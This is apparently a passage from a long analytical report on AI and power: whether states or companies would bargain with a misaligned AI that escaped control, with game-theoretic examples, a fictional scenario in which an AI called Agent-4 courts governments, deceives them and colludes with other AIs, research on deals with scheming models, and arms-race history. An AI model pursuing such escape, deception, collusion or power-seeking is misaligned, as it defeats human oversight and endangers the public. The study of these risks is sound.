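Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with the example of states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can be less responsive to them. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because its institutions were already strong. Democratic institutions might survive automation in the same way, although Norway still needs its citizens to work and serve in its army.

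Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet they keep their votes and governments spend heavily on them. This may be partly because younger workers care about their parents and expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone worked, that source of support would be gone, but far more voters would have an interest in protecting people without jobs.

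AI could also give citizens more power over their governments. People could use it to understand proposed laws, uncover corruption or organise campaigns. Whether this outweighed the government's advantages would depend on who controlled the best systems and whether citizens could use them without the government's permission. If a few officials or companies kept control, the result would be more like an ordinary concentration of power than the loss of influence by all humans that Kulveit and colleagues fear most.

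### The November 2026 quarrel over handing decisions to AI

The arguments so far concern power that people lose unintentionally. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever give it up deliberately. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI.

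Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, both said humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

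All three leaders say that AI should not rule over people. They also run or help run competing companies, so Altman and Wang had a commercial reason to distance themselves from the views that Axios attributed to Anthropic's employees.

Amodei's distinction works well for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can see whether the car has reached it. The distinction is less clear for much government work. An official who has AI rank military targets or decide which tax returns to investigate may have no independent way to tell whether it has done the task well. A government could hand over hundreds of such tasks, one at a time, without anyone proposing that AI should govern.

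## Would a government or company strike a bargain with an AI it distrusts?

A government can come to defer to an AI without deciding to, but it has to agree to a bargain. In Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, explained why a government might agree. He imagined a misaligned AI that had escaped its developers' control in the country leading the AI race. The AI would need its own data centres and robots, and countries behind in the race would badly want its technology. His examples were North Korea, Russia and China.

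The AI would offer technology in return for infrastructure. A government would have good reason to distrust it, but Shulman expected the offer to include some benefits the government could check immediately. The government would also worry that if it refused, the leading countries would keep pulling ahead and another government might take the deal.

Lukas Gloor made a similar argument in 2016. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his suggestion that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, might offer itself to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". Shulman expects lagging states to trade a great deal for AI if the great powers distrust one another so much that they have already neglected safety.

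### A fictional offer to several dozen governments

AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, written to explore a forecast, describes such an offer. Its author thinks the events are the most likely result of the starting assumptions, and two colleagues consider them at least plausible.

In November 2027, leaders in several dozen countries receive a message from an American AI called Agent-4. They know that the US government has ordered its developer to shut it down because ambiguous test results suggested it was misaligned. Agent-4 claims that the real reason was its refusal to serve American dominance. It concedes that the leaders can't fully trust it but argues that they should trust the United States even less, since the Americans are less than a year from building an AI that would let them dominate everyone.

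Any state that runs Agent-4 in its own data centres will get the technology to keep level with the United States for a while. The state will supposedly be able to see everything Agent-4 does and switch it off at any time. A state that declines will fall behind those that accept. Agent-4 also points out to some leaders that it could help them personally.

The United States threatens to restrict trade with any state that hosts Agent-4 and to expel its diplomats. It also offers to divide 15% of its AI computing power among states that turn Agent-4 down, and to give them access to Elara-3, a more trustworthy model. In return, those states must let American auditors search their large data centres for Agent-4. The United States opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors and gives its closest allies a vote on some major decisions.

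Those allies accept quickly, and some other countries follow. But over a dozen states refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. The American offer would leave them dependent on the United States, which hasn't promised them its future models. They believe a copy of Agent-4 would give them a frontier AI under their own control.

The governments that host Agent-4 begin cautiously, giving it low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals, and some governments then use it for policing, where it sharply reduces crime. As tension with the United States grows, many also let it direct weapons. Eventually Agent-4 and a Chinese AI make a deal with Elara-3. The host governments hear about an arms control treaty, but not about the AIs' agreement to divide up outer space. Years later, the authoritarian governments fall, realising too late that the AIs have betrayed them.

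A story can't show how likely any of this is. The American offer works only if auditors can recognise Agent-4 on a server, which the author calls highly uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two colleagues, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the organisation's exercises. But the states' reason for refusing the offer is believable. They want independence, so more computing power on the same terms might not change their minds.

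### Twelve states and one offer

Each state could be right to accept an AI's offer even though all of them would regret it. Suppose, for example, that an AI makes the same offer to twelve states. A state gets 0.6 if it accepts and 0.3 if it refuses, but each acceptance adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which all twelve lose everything. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

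| Other states that accept | This state accepts | This state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| **5** | 0.42 | 0.225 |
| **11** | 0.24 | 0.135 |

The twelve players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accepting, whatever the others do. But if all twelve accept, the chance of disaster is 60% and each expects only 0.24, compared with 0.30 if all refuse.

The first states to accept will probably think they chose well. Even when nine have accepted, each of them can expect 0.33, which is more than if every state had refused. Only when an eleventh state accepts do those that accepted become worse off than if all had refused. States that refuse lose from the start, as does the rest of the world, which shares the danger and gets nothing in return.

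A counter-offer could make refusal the better choice whatever the others did, but it would have to raise the value of refusing from 0.3 to just over 0.57. Sanctions alone would have to cut the value of accepting from 0.6 to about 0.31 to have the same effect. Combining the two would require less of each.

The AI might not have to offer as much as 0.6. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models what people can get by bargaining with an AI. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In the twelve-state example, an offer of 0.34 is enough to make accepting the better choice in every case. If all twelve states accepted, each could expect only about 0.14, less than half of what it would get if they all refused.

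An AI might still be generous, since it gives up very little by sharing its software with another country. The states could also protect themselves by bargaining as a group, because the AI could no longer make them compete for a deal. But states that can bargain together could probably also agree to refuse the AI's offer.

### Would leaders be so rash?

Patel doubted that even China or Russia would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never chosen the officials who controlled it and had nothing against humanity, and it could promise its partners better treatment later. The AI might give up little by keeping that promise, so a leader who believed it wouldn't necessarily be stupid.

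Patel himself then gave a human example of successful deception. For decades, Lyndon Johnson persuaded segregationist politicians that he was on their side, and they helped him rise. As president, he did the opposite of what they expected. His supporters were experienced politicians, so experience may not be enough to protect a government. But they had no warning that politicians like Johnson were generally dangerous, whereas many people now give that warning about misaligned AI.

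Fear of a rival may matter more than persuasion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. In the twelve-state example, a single state that accepts adds only 5 points to the risk. If no other state accepted, it would gain by accepting unless this added more than 50 points.

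Rulers also want to stay in power, and a dictator who worries about popular generals has even more reason to worry about an AI he can't control. He would probably reject an offer to let it run his army, but few leaders would face that choice all at once. In the scenario, governments start with harmless work and give Agent-4 more power when a crisis makes it risky to refuse. A leader who expects to lose a war or be overthrown within the year may also care little about a later danger.

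There is little direct evidence of how officials would respond to an AI's offer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials of a leading country under attack have strong reasons to oppose the AI. An exercise in which players govern a weak country and receive an attractive offer would be more revealing.

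### Can anyone believe an AI's promise?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model of war to ask whether people and AI could settle their conflicts peacefully. In the model, two sides want a resource worth 1, and war would destroy 20% of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect to get 0.4 from war. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4, so rational opponents should normally reach a deal.

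In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains that bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no split can give them both that much. He expects such disagreements to be common because AI's abilities are hard to measure and people may assume it will always be docile.

The other difficulty is that AI keeps improving. Imagine that a state could defeat the AI it hosts 90% of the time, so fighting is worth 0.72 to the state and 0.08 to the AI. They agree that the state will keep 0.8. Two years later, the AI has improved and the state would win only 20% of the time. Fighting is then worth 0.16 to the state, and the AI can demand nearly everything above that, because nobody can make it keep the original agreement.

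Goldstein adds that a deal is especially unstable when it changes the balance of power, as a deal over strategic high ground would. Shulman's bargain would also do this, because the AI asks for data centres and robots, which would make it stronger and help it break its promise. A government that thought ahead would have a strong reason to refuse.

But a weak state may be losing power anyway. If it expects a rival to dominate it within a few years, it has to choose between the rival and the AI, and it can't trust either. Agent-4's message relies on this comparison. Goldstein also notes that countries with weak political institutions are more prone to civil war, and worries about an AI rebellion in one of them. The states most tempted by a bargain may therefore be the least able to take back control.

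Mohseni considers how long an AI that didn't care about people would keep sharing resources with them. If it could produce 90% of its output without people, it would gain at most 10% from their cooperation, so it would give up no more than a tenth of the resources. Once it could manage without them, it would share only if they could still seriously harm it. A government might get decades of benefits if AI remained dependent on human workers and factories, or much less if robots soon replaced them. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that this dependence will shrink as AI improves.

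Short exchanges require less trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete soon and check, instead of long-term promises. A state could demand a working piece of technology before providing any computing power, then repeat the exchange. This protects the state from being cheated in any single trade. But each trade also gives the AI a little more power, so a series of trades that each benefit the state may leave it unable to refuse a harmful one.

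### Recognising the offer

A government may not know that it is bargaining with an AI. Patel suggested that an AI could pose as a criminal group that needed a server farm because ordinary companies wouldn't rent it one. Officials who would reject an openly misaligned AI might accept a contract from what looked like a foreign company. Checking large customers' identities would help, but it wouldn't stop a leader who knew the customer was an AI and wanted the deal.

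It can be just as hard to tell whether an AI is dangerous. In the scenario, the warning about Agent-4 comes from the United States, which would benefit if other countries stayed dependent on American AI. A real government might also doubt such a warning, especially after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A joint assessment by experts from rival countries would be harder to dismiss as American propaganda, even if their tests were no more reliable.

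### Do present models want to bargain?

The AI Shulman describes pursues its aims for months and across many copies of itself. The evidence from present models is much weaker. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to them if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose.

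Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to take its objections to Fish, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude wanted the money. It also provides little evidence about whether a model would seek out a deal on its own.

Other models have deceived people or knowingly broken rules to get a higher score, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. This behavior is worrying, but it falls far short of seeking lasting power or negotiating with a foreign government.

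AI's lack of ability may not prevent such a bargain for long. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, kept doubling at its recent rate, it would reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, in under ten months. It is less clear whether a future model will have aims that last long enough to bargain over.

### The allies of Cortés and Pizarro

Shulman supported his argument with the Spanish conquest of the Americas, in which small groups of invaders gained local allies and later subjugated them. Kokotajlo (2020) had drawn the same analogy in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Kokotajlo also helped plan the AI Futures scenario, so the scenario and the analogy aren't independent support for the argument.

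Kokotajlo concludes from the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas that an AI might not need overwhelming technology to take over, if it could turn people against each other. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final attack on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of their allies too. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war, and later allied with some of the Inca generals.

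Historians agree that the allies were essential, but their accounts make the Spanish look less impressive. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall disputes that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, he argues that local peoples were pursuing their own political aims and that the conquest was in many ways a civil war between them. This fits Shulman's argument quite well, since it depends on allies who think they are using the newcomer. It gives less support to the idea that a small, clever force can conquer almost anyone.

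Sharman (2019) argues in *Empires of the weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century. Europeans deferred to strong states in Asia and Africa, and gained control of the seas largely because those states weren't interested in the sea. StrategyPage's review of the book, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, notes that Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military skill, and mostly held small coastal areas elsewhere.

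That weakens Kokotajlo's third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean but didn't conquer the empires behind them. After readers stressed the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He removed the limit after reading three long history books, but Sharman's account is a good reason to restore it. The analogy would then apply more to states already in crisis than to stable ones.

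Betrayal is also too simple an account of why the Tlaxcaltecs became Cortés's most important allies. Archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that they had resisted the Aztec empire for decades and fought the Spanish before joining them. The region's empires usually taxed the peoples they defeated without trying to run their politics or religion, so the Tlaxcaltecs had little reason to expect the direct control that Spain later imposed.

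The Tlaxcaltecs still got part of what they wanted. Their old enemy, the Aztecs, fell, and for the rest of the sixteenth century the Tlaxcaltecs cited their loyalty to argue for some self-government under Spain. A state that helped a misaligned AI might also do better than its neighbours for a while. But the Tlaxcaltecs could bargain with Spain because it still needed soldiers for other wars. An AI that no longer needed people would have less reason to reward past loyalty.

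Governments today have had far more warning about powerful AI than the Tlaxcaltecs had about the Spanish, who reached them only months after landing. But governments have no experience of dealing with such an AI either, and they could make a similar mistake by assuming that it would behave like a foreign ally or a contractor.

### What would be different for a company

A company has less freedom than a state to make such a bargain. Police can search its data centres, courts can order it to stop, and its owners can replace or sue its managers. A government that hosts an AI faces sanctions and perhaps attack, but no higher authority can send inspectors without its consent. A company would therefore have more reason to keep the bargain secret, or to move to a country that approved of it.

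On the other hand, a company can go bankrupt and leave others to pay. Suppose a data-centre company worth $2 billion could earn $500 million by hosting an AI, with a 10% chance of an accident that does $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the owners can lose only their $2 billion, so their expected loss is $200 million. Hosting the AI would be worthwhile for them on average even if courts worked perfectly, unless the managers also risked prison.

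A developer that begins to distrust its best model might keep it running even without an offer from it, because the model is already doing valuable work on the developer's computers. Shulman expects close competition between companies to encourage this. He therefore wants governments to limit the race, though he warns that they might also set weak standards for fear of foreign competition.

Some researchers want developers to bargain with AI they distrust. The developer would offer a misaligned model something, such as money or computing power, to reveal its own faults or report other models. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* says such deals require an AI that is unlikely to succeed in taking over, has some basic trust in the developer, and wants something the developer can provide without giving up much. Shulman's AI might not meet the first condition, especially once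 it had a country's support.

These deals would also give the developer evidence that could make later models safer, whereas a state in Shulman's argument would give the AI more power. But Transformer points out that a model might misbehave just to have evidence to sell. A model might also doubt any offer, because researchers often deceive models in tests. And if a developer bargains with one copy, it is unclear whether the others would feel bound by the agreement.

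Courts can't yet do much to enforce a bargain with an AI, since an AI can't own property or sign a contract. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems these rights, so that they would have more to gain from peaceful trade. A developer could then sue an AI that broke an agreement, and the AI could sue a developer that didn't pay. Mohseni accepts that this could work while the AI gains more from trading with people than from breaking its agreements. If the AI came to gain more from breaking them, the law would protect the developer only if someone could still enforce it against the AI.

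## What do past arms races show?

No court could make rival states hold back in past arms races either, yet some of those races slowed or stopped. For each race, it helps to ask what advantage the rivals wanted, what safety they gave up to get it, and what ended or limited the competition.

### Battleships after HMS Dreadnought

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose ten heavy guns and steam turbines made older battleships look obsolete, including those that had given Britain a large lead over Germany. But the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships, so Britain couldn't have kept that lead just by waiting.

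Germany wanted a fleet that would make it a world power. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz reasoned that Britain would avoid fighting even a smaller German fleet if victory might leave the Royal Navy too weak to face anyone else. But Britain responded by building more ships and moving closer to France. By 1914, Germany had the world's second-largest navy, but it was still about 40% smaller than Britain's.

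Exaggerated fears sped up the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In 1909, British officials suspected that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published schedule. The navy wanted six new battleships and ministers hoping to save money offered four, but after a public outcry the government ordered eight. The German speed-up turned out to be much smaller than officials had feared.

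The navies also took risks with their own crews. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, three British battlecruisers blew up, killing more than 3,000 men. The usual explanation is that British crews had learned to fire as fast as possible and saved time by piling up explosive charges outside the magazines and leaving fire doors open. Germany had tightened its precautions after a similar fire nearly destroyed one of its ships the year before.

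Budget limits did more than diplomacy to slow the naval race between Britain and Germany. By 1912, Germany feared France and Russia enough to put its army first, and it cut back on battleships. Talks with Britain failed that year, partly because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. The naval race had eased before war broke out in 1914, so it is hard to blame the war mainly on that race.

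### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was about four. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on this "missile gap", although officials briefed him on the actual situation before the election.

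The United States had made a similar mistake about bombers a few years earlier. In 1956, a spy plane photographed a large number of Soviet bombers at one base. Analysts assumed that other bases had as many, but the photographed base held the whole fleet. The US Air Force responded to the imaginary gap by expanding its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers.

Satellite photographs corrected US estimates of Soviet missiles from 1960 onwards, but they didn't stop the race. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the Air Force wanted even more and the government doubted that Congress would accept fewer. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had over 1,000 long-range missiles too. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful. Kennedy's government knew it was far ahead and kept building, so pressure at home can keep a race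 going after the fear that started it has gone.

The U.S. Air Force kept some of its bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961, one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a single switch in one of its two bombs prevented a full nuclear explosion. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. The flights made a successful surprise attack less likely but increased the risk of an accident.

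Nobody knew how likely an accidental explosion was. Weapon designers often put the chance at one in a million, without saying whether they meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If they meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 carried a total risk of about 1%.

By 1972, engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, had developed much safer designs. But the armed forces resisted changing weapons they already had, and some of the laboratory's managers worried that a refit would look like an admission of past mistakes. Weapons that didn't meet the 1968 safety standards stayed on alert until 1990.

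### Minutes to decide

Missiles also left leaders very little time to think. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory, but a launch from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven minutes. A government that acted quickly could fire its own missiles before the enemy destroyed them, but it had less time to find out whether the attack was real.

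On November 9, 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live display at the North American warning centre. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles, so commanders saw reports of 2 incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Each time, other sensors showed nothing unusual and officers called off the alert.

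The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter to expect more false alarms but said "human safeguards" would prevent a disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan, however, argued that the same errors could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

A hypothetical example supports him. Suppose a system gives two false alarms a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 0.1%. Then only about one alarm in 2,000 is real, and officers are right to doubt each one. But if a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1% in a single week, an alarm that week has about a one in five chance of being real. Officers who had calmly handled dozens of false alarms in peacetime might respond very differently to that one.

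In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when its computers reported one American missile and then four more. He decided to wait for other evidence, and none came. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov had good reason to doubt the warning because the system was new and he expected a real attack to begin with more than five missiles. A system with a better record would have been harder to overrule, as in the earlier example of the general staff and its AI adviser.

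### Locks on American weapons

In 1960, American inspectors in Europe found nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands.

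The armed forces objected that locks would make nuclear weapons less ready for use. They had some grounds, since the batteries in early models could run down without warning. In 1974, the defence secretary discovered that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the code for America's long-range missiles was eight zeros until 1977, though the Air Force says it never used such a code to enable a missile.

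Commanders accepted the locks more readily once they saw that they could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. Precautions in AI products are similarly easier to adopt when they also bring an advantage, such as the reliability that customers want.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they could order a response, so they built Perimeter, a partly automated system that went into service in 1985. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in an underground bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles across the country. When the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair learned about Perimeter, he was uneasy that a false reading could lead to nuclear war with so few people and so much automation involved.

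Perimeter may also have made war less likely. Leaders who knew that their country could retaliate after their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could hardly deter the United States. No treaty or accident has led Russia to shut Perimeter down, and it is reportedly still in use.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

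The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. In 1974, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became the centre of the largest biological weapons programme ever known. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, some of them in plants that could also make civilian products.

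The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials apparently believed that it was still developing them in secret. Cheating looked attractive either way. If the Americans were keeping the ban, the Soviet Union would have weapons its rival lacked, and if they weren't, it would avoid falling behind.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later became the second most senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started production without replacing it. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, since the truth would have exposed the programme. This secrecy kept doctors and residents from learning what had happened.

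Western governments learned the size of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than the West had suspected. Alibekov confirmed this after defecting in 1992. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to the programme that year, after the Soviet collapse, but Western governments have continued to doubt that Russia fully complied.

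### Why some treaties held

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also had no inspectors, but it worked much better. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and, with a few exceptions, built no new battleships for a decade.

Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreigners could watch, so a country that found a rival cheating would have had time to respond. All the governments wanted to save money after the First World War, and Britain couldn't afford to outbuild the United States. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for limits on new American and British bases in the western Pacific.

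The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the rivals competed by building those instead. Japanese nationalists also resented the ratio, and by 1934 Japan preferred to leave the treaty. The limits on battleships expired at the end of 1936, after about 14 years.

The first nuclear agreements relied on satellites, which can show missile silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carries. Later treaties therefore added inspections. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, Russia also stopped sharing the required data, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), though both countries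 said they still observed the limits.

New START's limits outlasted its inspections by almost six years. The United States and Russia could already destroy each other, so a few hundred extra warheads would have gained either country little. Each could also respond if it discovered the other was cheating.

New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The United States wants a new agreement to include China, which has far fewer warheads and refuses to join, while Russia wants Britain and France included. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal deal between the United States and Russia to avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to discuss keeping the treaty's limits. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal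 Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that President Trump and the leaders of Russia and China agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but this agreement doesn't limit any country's weapons.

The naval and nuclear limits lasted while each side could detect serious cheating in time to respond and still preferred the limits to an open race. Cheating on the biological weapons ban was hard to detect because a state could hide a weapons plant inside an ordinary industry. Cheating on AI limits would be hard to detect for a similar reason, since a data centre can serve customers one week and train a dangerous model the next.

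### Do arms races cause wars?

Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Grey, thought that the arms race before 1914 had made war inevitable. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* points out that the 1930s seemed to prove him wrong, since Britain, France and the United States had failed to arm fast enough against Germany, Italy and Japan. Both examples are famous because they ended in a world war. Nobody would be left to write the history of a race that ended in full nuclear war, and races that ended peacefully attract much less attention.

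Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by counting many disputes between states. In 1979, Michael Wallace found that disputes during an arms race nearly always ended in war. Paul Diehl objected in 1983 that he couldn't reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race. He also objected that Wallace had counted many pairs of enemies in the world wars as separate cases, so a few wars supplied most of the evidence. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined the competing measures and lists of disputes. The last row of the table shows one of Sample's tests, which used Diehl's measure.

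| | Disputes during an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The difference Diehl found could easily be due to chance, but the one Sample found is too large for that. Removing the disputed cases from the world wars didn't change Sample's result much. Still, about three-quarters of the disputes during arms races did not become wars. States also arm against the countries they expect to fight, so some of the wars that followed arms races might have happened anyway.

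These counts would also miss any arms race that frightened two countries into avoiding disputes altogether. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore looked at whole periods of rivalry, including the quiet years, and still found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely.

For AI, it might be more useful to know how often rivals in a race have accidents with their own technology. Nobody has compiled a comparable count of these accidents, and governments hid many of them for years.

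### Is AI competition an arms race?

Wallace defined an arms race by abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rival countries. Spending normally grew 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but more than 10% in a race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies this test and concludes that AI competition does not meet it. In 2020, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of its budget. That figure is too old to show whether AI competition meets the test in 2026, but most AI spending still comes from companies with products to sell.

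AI also has many uses besides fighting. Scharre compares it to electricity. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Cambridge objects that the arms-race metaphor presents a technology that could help many economies grow as a contest that only one country can win. Unlike a Chinese battleship, a better medicine that China develops with AI can benefit Americans too.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that AI competition has no finish line and that leads don't last. When OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, it revealed little about how the model worked. But rivals now knew that the approach succeeded, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Navies likewise learned what to build from *Dreadnought* after 1906. Past arms races had no finish line either, so these points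 are better objections to the word "race" than to the comparison with those arms races. The points would also be weaker if AI that speeds up AI research let a leader keep pulling ahead, although Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this down.

Calling something an arms race can affect policy whether or not the label is accurate. The think tank CEPA notes that people usually declare an arms race to win more spending, to criticise those in power, or to call for measures against a danger. Kennedy's claim of a missile gap served the first two purposes. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of an AI race could create one, because each country's extra spending would convince the other that the threat was real.

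Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which means that steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. He still thinks military competition could lead to rushed testing, and he notes that testing can be rushed even without a foreign rival. Schedule pressure led the US military to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous loss of lift while developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft. This loss of lift caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

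The comparison with weapons is weakest when the danger comes from the AI itself. A government that builds battleships mostly fears the enemy's ships, but one that builds a misaligned AI has reason to fear its own system. Goldsboro and Sverdlovsk are closer precedents than the naval race because in both cases a country's weapons endangered its own people. But those weapons had no goals. A hydrogen bomb can go off by accident, but a misaligned AI could also pursue its goals by behaving well only during inspections or offering to work for another government.

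## What happened when states promoted an industry they also had to keep safe?

A government that wants an industry to beat foreign rivals often also has to decide when that industry must stop, and succeeding at one job can mean failing at the other. President Trump and China's State Council both want their countries' AI companies to lead, so any agency they ask to restrain those companies will face this conflict.

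Suppose a new product would bring the country a benefit of 10, and an accident would cause 200 in harm. The government should stop the product if the chance of an accident is above 5%, because 5% of 200 is 10. But a ministry that has promised to build up the industry also gets credit for its growth. If that credit is worth another 10 to its officials, they will allow the product unless the chance is above 10%. They will also estimate the chance themselves, usually with data from the company.

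An agency whose only job is safety can make the opposite mistake. If its officials take the full blame for an accident but get credit for only half the benefit, they will block any product with a risk above 2.5%, and the public will lose some worth having.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep making nuclear weapons, encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations, and protect the public from the dangers of those stations. The country had no immediate need for the electricity, and *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the hurry to build mostly to officials' fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead. One AEC commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race".

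In January 1956, a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and in August its commissioners voted three to one to approve construction. They reasoned that waiting might delay an important programme, and that the companies could answer the safety questions before they started the reactor.

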